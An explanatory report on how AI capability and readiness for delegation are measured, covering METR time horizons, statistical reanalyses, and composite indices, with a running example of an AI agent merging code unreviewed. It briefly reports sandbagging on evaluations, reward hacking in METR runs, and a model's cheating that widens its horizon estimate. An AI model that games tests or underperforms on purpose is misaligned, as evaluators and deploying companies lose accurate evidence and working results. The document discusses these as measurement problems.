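# Indicators of gradual AI capability change and of readiness to hand decisions to AI systems

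## What is being measured, and what does it mean to hand a decision to AI?

Indicators of AI capability and readiness are measurements that researchers, companies and governments use to track what AI systems can do and which decisions people could justifiably leave to them. They include test scores, logs from systems in use, incident reports, and checks on how well people supervise AI. Much of the method comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, because the central difficulty is the same. Researchers can't observe an ability directly, so they have to infer it from performance.

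Code review is a useful example. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", a page that shows the lines to add and remove, where colleagues comment before someone merges the change into the main version. The code-hosting company GitHub introduced the pull request in 2008 with a merge button that stayed inactive until at least one other developer had approved. In *Code review in the age of AI*, GitHub maintains that developers will always make the final decision. Some companies now leave that decision to AI for some changes. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a codebase at the web-hosting company Vercel that receives over 400 pull requests a week. A person used to approve every one, but an AI agent now reviews and merges more than half of them alone. *LGTM Characteristics of Auto Merged LLM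 based Agentic PRs* (2026) examines other projects that skip human review of agent-written code. Suppose a company with a similar codebase is deciding whether to do the same.

### Four questions about one merge

The company might begin by asking whether the agent can tell a sound change from a faulty one. This is a question about capability, meaning what the agent can do when its operators set it up well and it tries. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defines the term similarly, as what a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Our definition includes setup because an agent that can open every file and run the tests may find faults that the same agent would miss if shown only the changed lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats tools, settings and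 computing budget as part of the description of a capability test.

What an agent can do may differ a good deal from what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain gender or age, so its allocations are worse than it is capable of making. Similarly, a code-reviewing agent might find most faults when asked to look hard, but approve changes with little scrutiny when not asked. The technical word for a tendency is "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same distinction between propensity and capability.

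Tendencies need a different kind of scale, too. More capability normally makes success likelier, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. One test item from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), so a timid chooser and a reckless one both get it wrong. They model the chance of success as a hill:

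P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band in which the task goes well, a sets the steepness of the sides, and A scales the top of the hill to 1. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. As u goes to infinity, the hill loses its far side and becomes a curve that only rises, which is a standard model of capability. A code reviewer's performance follows the hill as its caution increases, because an agent with too little caution lets faults through and one with too much refers everything back to the engineers, which saves no work.

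The company decides what an AI system is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user, and treats it as a choice separate from capability. Developers may require a very capable agent to consult someone before each step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow job. The essay also separates autonomy from the range of actions available to the agent. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator is highly autonomous, but there is little it can do. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes similar distinctions. It lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances" as different sources of risk, and counts both access to tools and the level of human oversight as affordances.

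Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools available for understanding and correcting what AI systems do. If the agent merges a change that opens a security hole, whether anyone notices before an attacker does depends on this capacity. A human signature on every pull request is weak evidence of it because reviewers may show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency to rely on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny. An engineer who approves forty agent-written changes in one morning is probably an example.

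### Agents, benchmarks and indicators

Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that adaptively performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent without reference to oversight, as software that is built around one or more AI models and that operates and takes actions in an environment. This broader definition is more useful when the amount of oversight varies, because the company's agent still counts as an agent when someone starts to check its work.

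A benchmark is a standardised test in which evaluators run different systems on a fixed set of tasks and compare the results. For the code reviewer, it might be 1,000 old pull requests, some with faults that programmers discovered later. The score is an indicator, which is a quantity that people can observe repeatedly and take as a sign of something they cannot observe directly. Other indicators include the share of the agent's merges that engineers later reverse, and the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert working time, at which a system is expected to succeed at a stated rate.

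Benchmark scores are leading indicators because evaluators can collect them before deployment, in time to prevent a bad decision. However, a model's score on a test can differ from its performance on the job. If the test uses old pull requests, the model may have seen them during training, which inflates its score. The model may also "sandbag", or perform below its capability on an evaluation.

Lagging indicators are records of use and of what went wrong, such as reversed merges, outages and incident reports. They come from the real job, but they arrive late and include only the faults that somebody found. If the company's incident count falls after it stops reviewing merges, the count alone cannot show whether the agent improved or people stopped looking. Recording near misses shortens the delay somewhat, because the company can learn that something is wrong before a disaster happens. The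 EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A small-scale example is a bad merge that an engineer undoes before it reaches any customer.

### From a score to a hidden quantity

Suppose the agent catches 80% of the faults in the benchmark's 1,000 old pull requests. The company wants to know how well it will do on next month's. To predict that, evaluators usually assume that the system has an underlying level of ability that produced the old results and will also produce the new ones. They can't observe this level directly, so they infer it from the pattern of successes and failures.

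Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score. People trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. For most AI benchmarks, no one has a comparable explanation of how a model's ability produces its percentage score.

Single results are especially hard to interpret because most tasks draw on several abilities at once. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) uses the example of an agent that must find a reward hidden in a three-dimensional space. The agent might fail because it does not grasp that an object still exists when out of sight, because it forgot where it had been, or because it navigates badly. Only a varied set of tasks, some that strain memory and some that do not, can separate these explanations.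 Similarly, an agent that misses a fault in a pull request may lack any of several abilities, or the evaluators may have set it up poorly. The EU code therefore calls for developers of the riskiest models to adapt prompts, tools and computing time until the tests draw out as much of the capability as possible.

The hidden quantity is still an assumption. Truong and Koyejo describe a rival family of "network models", in which no single ability lies behind the answers. Instead, performances on different items influence one another directly, and a total only summarises the pattern. They add that data often cannot distinguish between the two kinds of model. If one ability lies behind the 80%, the company can infer something from it about performance on kinds of code that the benchmark left out, but otherwise it may be able to infer very little.

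### Ordered scales and interval scales

In the 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by what their numbers mean. On an ordinal (ordered) scale, a higher number means only that there is more of the thing being measured. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number also mean equal differences in the thing. The table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* classifies raw scores as ordinal and Celsius temperature as interval.

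The change from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the change from 20°C to 30°C, and the two are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But the ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. The number doubles from 10°C to 20°C, while the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50°F to 68°F. An article on the *theory of measurement* in the papers of the philosopher Patrick Suppes explains that this is because people chose both the unit and the zero point of these scales.

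The gaps between exam marks depend on the questions as well as the students. Three students might score 50, 60 and 70 on one paper, then 40, 43 and 60 on a second paper on the same subject with more hard questions. Their order is the same but the gaps are no longer equal, even though the students haven't changed.

An ordered scale is enough to show that this year's system is better than last year's. Showing that progress was faster this year than last means comparing two differences, which requires a scale with equal intervals, at least over the range in question. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 70% in one year and from 70% to 80% in the next, progress may have slowed, or the remaining questions may be much harder. Rescaling the scores does not obviously help. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists standard scores, which express each score as a distance from the average, under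 interval scales, but with a question mark.

Statisticians have disagreed about these categories for decades. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) objects to statistical software that relies on them, and argues that people who use the categories never answered the original criticisms. The objection is fair, but a looser rule about which statistics to compute would not restore the gaps between the three students.

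### Handover by degrees

A company has many options between ignoring the agent and giving it full control of the codebase. The agent may only advise, commenting on a pull request while a person decides whether to merge it. It may prepare the merge and wait for a person's approval, which is called having a human in the loop. Handover begins when the company lets the agent make a class of decisions without a person approving each one. Engineers may still read all, a tenth, or none of the merged changes the next morning.

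*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* divides a similar range by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, or observer. An operator does the planning and asks the agent for help. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and carries out the work, but the consultant may be unable to take direct control.

How much the company hands over also depends on which decisions are in the class. It hands over more by leaving changes to the login system unreviewed than by leaving spelling corrections in the documentation unreviewed. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes the same point about far larger stakes. It is mainly about full deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of managing the risks from AI, including making the strategic decisions. It treats this as the end of a spectrum and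 expects people to defer completely on some tasks, while keeping others under control, well before then. It also says the systems must be competent at work whose results people cannot easily check, and must not be working against the people who rely on them. A benchmark of fault-finding provides evidence about the first requirement but very little about the second.

### Readiness belongs to an arrangement

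An AI system is ready to be handed a given decision if doing so would be justified under a given form of oversight. The claim that "the model is ready" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the decision and who will oversee the system. Safety engineers include the same condition in a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given operational context".

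An example with invented numbers shows why the blanks matter. Suppose the agent merges 200 changes a week and one in 100 contains a serious fault, which makes two faults a week. Engineers catch 90% of these in later checks, before they do damage, so a fault does damage about once every five weeks. Then a better model arrives, and only one in 200 of its merges contains a serious fault, so the company lets it merge 800 changes a week. The same engineers now have four times as much to check, and they catch only half of the faults in time. The agent now produces four serious faults a week and two of them do damage, ten times as many as before, even though its error rate has halved.

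Readiness can also disappear without any change in the model. For example, a handover that once made sense may no longer do so if two experienced engineers resign or the product starts to handle medical records.

### Why slow change escapes notice

Suppose the agent lets through 20 faults in every 1,000 merges, and this rate falls by 5% a month. With 1,000 merges a month, the engineers would expect 20 faults in the first month, 19 in the second and about 11 after a year. Counts of this size vary by four or five through chance alone, so nobody could see the improvement from one month to the next. People who compare each month only with the one before could miss the whole change, and they could as easily miss a decline in their own checking.

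Common working habits also make gradual change harder to notice. As an agent gets better, engineers give it harder work, so it may seem to fail about as often as before. Permissions grow through small exemptions, each reasonable given the last. When the best systems come close to full marks on a benchmark, evaluators replace it with a harder one, and a score of 40% on the new test has no obvious relation to 95% on the old one.

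To track gradual changes in capability, evaluators need to measure repeatedly on a fixed scale. They can either reuse the same tasks under the same conditions or use new tasks whose difficulty has been calibrated against the old ones. Both approaches are hard to sustain when systems improve quickly. Grading tasks by how long they take a human expert is appealing partly because the unit, at least, stays the same when evaluators replace the tasks.

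## How is progress measured by the length of tasks AI can finish?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, then finds the length at which AI agents start to fail. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They wanted to compare systems as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and o1 (late 2024). No single benchmark could do this, because a test easy enough for GPT-2 to partly pass would be trivial for o1.

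The result for each system is its time horizon. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The version of the set that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, and the easiest only require looking up a fact. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, criticises the method but praises the tasks. He describes one of the hardest, which is to write software that matches payments across currencies and time zones without counting any twice. Human experts needed 23 hours 37 minutes for it on average.

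METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person affects the result less. For example, times of 30, 60 and 240 minutes have an ordinary average of 110 minutes but a geometric mean of about 76. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

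METR then turns the AI model into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes it the results of its actions. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small, separate group of tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work as intended, and rescore those runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

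An agent's success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply P falls as t increases. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and P is 50%. Base-2 logarithms count doublings, so each doubling of task length lowers the left-hand side by β, whether the task grows from 10 minutes to 20 or from 10 hours to 20.

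Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β is 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, or about a fifth as long, which is about 24 minutes. The same curve predicts a success rate of 65% on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

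GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was close to this example. METR first estimated its time horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those figures imply a β of about 0.56.

METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limits, Kwa points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved. If it starts to complete a few of the very long tasks that it used to fail, the fitted curve becomes flatter and drops below 80% at a shorter task length. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR wanted a method that people could easily understand, and the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought.

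### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

An agent's time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the agent can work unattended. A weak agent could run all night without finishing anything. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

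An agent with a 50% success rate overall can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could tell in advance which tasks belong to the first third could delegate those with much more confidence than the 50% rate suggests. If it can't tell, retrying won't help with the tasks that the agent always fails.

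METR's tasks need little background, so METR compares a two-hour task to work a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast.

In METR's sense, a long task is one whose later steps depend on earlier ones. An example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

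At the company that wants an agent to review and merge code, a review might take an engineer 10 minutes. An agent with the curve from the worked example would succeed at about 90% of these reviews, assuming they resemble METR's tasks. A 10% failure rate is high for an agent that merges hundreds of changes a week. The horizon also doesn't measure whether the engineers would catch the failures, so it is evidence about capability but not about readiness.

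### The trend since 2019

METR tracks progress by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that horizons double at regular intervals. In March 2025, the plot showed that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The horizons of older models mostly fell and those of recent models rose:

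| Model | Original estimate (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Lower values at the start and higher ones at the end make the line steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. METR also moved the tests to different software, which by itself had some effect on the estimates. On the old tasks, the estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Part of these differences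 is chance variation between runs.

The choice of starting year matters even more. A trend line starting in 2019, using METR's original estimates for the three oldest models, has horizons doubling every 196 days, or growing about 3.6-fold a year. A line starting in 2024 has them doubling every 89 days, or growing about 17-fold a year.

METR's own staff have found the pace hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours just weeks later, and that by early March the forecast already looked too low.

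METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment and colleagues model an index called MCI in addition to the time horizon.

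A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the Time Horizon 1.1 figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. Because the tasks and the period both differ, the new figure doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

Extending the trend into the future is riskier than fitting it to past data. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. On the Time Horizon 1.1 data, however, Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable trends about equally well, and their forecasts differ greatly.

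### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. The longest tasks take around 30 hours. When an agent completes most of the long tasks, its 50% point falls at lengths where METR has few results, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

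An invented example shows how unstable this is. Suppose an agent completes 21 of 30 tasks (70%) that each take about 16 hours, and that β is again 0.6. The curve then crosses 50% at about 43 hours. If the agent completes three more of the tasks (80%), the horizon rises to about 79 hours.

Having few tasks made estimates less reliable even when horizons were short. *How to game the METR plot* examines the 59-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model completed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, which seems to put its horizon well above an hour, but it completed none of those between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The post objects to drawing conclusions about AI timelines, or competition between the United States and China, from 14 tasks.

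By early 2026 the uncertainty was much larger. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The lower end of the interval is more informative because the tasks the model completed support it directly.

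Choices in the analysis also matter more as the task set nears saturation, the point at which systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following chance patterns in the data too closely. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

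Cheating can widen the range further. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or over 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

No way of scoring a cheated run is neutral. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model could not have done the work honestly, which nobody has observed. Leaving it out avoids both problems but discards evidence about the tasks on which the model cheated, which may be the hardest. A company that plans to rely on the model has good reason to count cheating as failure, because cheating leaves it without working software whether or not the model could have done the work honestly. But the same rule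 may understate the most the model could do. The single horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reflects both the model's capability and its propensity to cheat, without separating them.

### Human time as a unit of difficulty

METR's formula treats every doubling of the time a task takes humans as an equal step in difficulty for AI. If that were true, the logarithm of human time would be an interval scale, and people could compare the size of gains made at different times. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

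Their first model replaces the straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve that consists of several smoothly joined pieces:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian allowed f to rise quickly, slowly or hardly at all, but never to fall. Each system has its own α, but all systems share the same β and f. Setting f(log₂ t) = log₂ t gives a version of METR's formula in which every system has the same steepness. Nguyen and Fithian used that version for comparison because it predicts better than METR's original.

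The second model uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test-takers' ability and test difficulty on one scale. In this model, two tasks that each take people an hour can differ in difficulty, depending on which systems solve them. The model starts from the typical difficulty for a task of that length, then adjusts it for the task's group of related tasks and for the individual task. It also accounts for how repeated runs tend to end the same way. All of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while the comparison model, which treats runs as independent, predicts about 60%. A sixth run on the same task therefore adds much less information than a first run on a new one.

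The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 groups of related tasks into five parts. They fitted each model to four parts and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every part once. Both of their models had better average scores than the comparison model on all 12 measures of accuracy, but for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

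The correction matters most for systems from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all three models give almost the same curves. The results suggest that some of the early gains were smaller than they looked, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also see no reason for the relationship to stay linear for tasks longer than those in the current set. If tasks of 50 to 200 hours were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could raise horizons sharply, and METR's formula would not show why.

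After rescaling, the second model's ability scores (α) match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than that model's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the labels in minutes and hours are somewhat off.

The human times are another source of error in the labels. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a handful of people or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis in late November with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. This makes sense because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the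 task can take longer than that.

A larger problem would arise if the people who set the times were unusually fast or slow. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the estimate were 10 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

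The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor shifts the whole line without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data can't rule this out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

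### Realism, reliability and scope

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results are almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. The agents don't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to conserve a scarce resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes. The tasks also require less value judgement, because a program must be able to score the result. Witkin takes these points from METR's own paper and gives METR credit for listing them, but thinks readers and experts have ignored them.

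METR largely accepts this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents did worse on messier ones. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For these reasons, METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI can automate all jobs. It still maintains that the growth is real, because it found similar exponential trends in other fields, although at very different levels.

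In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin argues that the benchmarks from other fields share the same faults. Many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. This is a fair point, because benchmarks with the same bias can't confirm one another. The objection is strongest against the absolute length of the horizons. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon for 80% success at about 4 hours on METR's tasks, while figures from inside OpenAI and Google imply 80% horizons of minutes on the companies' own work.

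Witkin also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own staff's peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That partly addresses the objection, but it doesn't make the sample large or representative, and people with that background may well be faster than the average programmer. ErnestScribbler's calculation suggests that this could change the horizons by perhaps a factor of two or so, but would have little effect on the doubling time unless the bias differs between short and long tasks.

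After METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, alarmed posts spread on social media, and some readers thought the model had gone beyond the chart's range. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a success rate of 50%, which is a low bar. At 80% or 95%, METR's existing tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement. He regards reliability as the main weakness of generative AI, and a chart of 50% horizons does not address it.

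METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. In the worked example above, the agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% has a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, since an agent can't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are alike.

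The similarity between the 50% and 80% trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they would look somewhat alike anyway. Even if the trends do match, a company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred learns little from the 50% trend about the length of task that AI can do reliably enough today. Marcus is right that the chart can't show how reliable agents are, and METR doesn't present the horizon as a measure of what an agent can do dependably.

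In his earlier essay, Marcus raised a more basic doubt about whether the time a task takes a person is a sensible measure of its difficulty for an AI. It seems to be for METR's software tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well overall, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They also note that METR found only a weak link for video understanding, as did Mertens and colleagues in 2026 for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. In such fields, a longer horizon need not mean much more ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, doesn't use human time, so it can combine many kinds of test, but its units are harder to interpret than minutes and hours.

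## How are many tests combined into one score?

A composite scale combines several indicators into one number or level. Examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and a final school grade that averages the marks in eight subjects. People can choose the indicators, their weights and the rule for combining them, as the school does. Or they can assume that one hidden quantity underlies all the results and estimate it with a statistical model, as Epoch AI does.

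The company with the code-reviewing agent could easily need a composite score. Suppose it is choosing between two agents and has tested both on old pull requests containing three kinds of fault. Agent A catches 90% of the logic errors, 90% of the changes that would slow the product down, and 10% of the security holes. Agent B catches 60% of each. Which agent scores higher overall depends on several choices about how to combine these results.

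### Choosing the parts

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to making these choices. It is about ranking countries, but little of its advice depends on that. It recommends ten steps. The builder first defines the concept, selects the indicators, fills in missing data and examines how the indicators relate to one another. The builder then puts the indicators on a common scale (normalisation), weights them, combines them and tests how far the result depends on the earlier choices. The last three steps are to break the composite back down into its parts, compare it with other measures and decide how to present it.

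The definition comes first because it should determine the indicators. Otherwise, builders tend to measure whatever they have data for. The handbook's example of a good framework is gross domestic product, which adds up different goods and services by weighting them by their prices. Economic theory explains why prices are suitable weights. AI abilities have no comparable weights, because no market sets the relative value of catching security holes and catching slow code.

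One way to combine tests is to base the score on a theory of human abilities. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define by comparison with a well-educated adult. They divide ability into ten domains, each worth a tenth of the total. The score is easy to understand, but a system with no ability in one domain could still reach 90%.

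The OECD instead rates AI on nine scales with five levels each in its AI Capability Indicators, also from 2025, and reports the nine levels side by side. Averaging them would assume that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5, which an ordered scale doesn't establish.

People who compile statistics have long disagreed about whether to combine a set of indicators into a single number. The handbook quotes a description of two camps. "Aggregators" think that a single number can capture something real and that it attracts the interest of journalists and policy makers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The handbook doesn't try to settle the dispute, but it warns that a composite can hide serious failings in one of its parts.

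### Putting results on a common scale

The company's three tests all give percentages, so it could combine them directly. Often the units differ, and builders have to convert them. Two common conversions are:

min–max: (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

z-score: (x − average) / standard deviation

Min–max scaling puts every indicator between 0 and 1, but one extreme result can set an end of the scale and squeeze all the others together. With the z-score, or standard score, extreme results keep a large influence on the total, which the builder may or may not want. Builders can also use ranks, which extreme results don't distort, but ranks ignore the size of the gaps between results, so an agent that comes first by one point gets the same credit as one that comes first by forty.

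How each test's results are converted to a common scale can affect the combined score as much as the weights do. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that includes a test of office work called AA-Briefcase. Part of the grading is choosing the better of two models' work on the same task. The results go into an Elo rating, a system also used in chess, which has no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and 1,500 becomes 50%. If it divided by 1,500 instead, the gap between models with those ratings would grow from 25 percentage points to 33.

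### Weights as rates of exchange

Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Category | Test | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from four long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks based on long professional documents | 5% |
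| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source code | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 | 40 hard problems with checkable answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 questions, graded for accuracy (10%) and for avoiding made-up answers (5%) | 15% |
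| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

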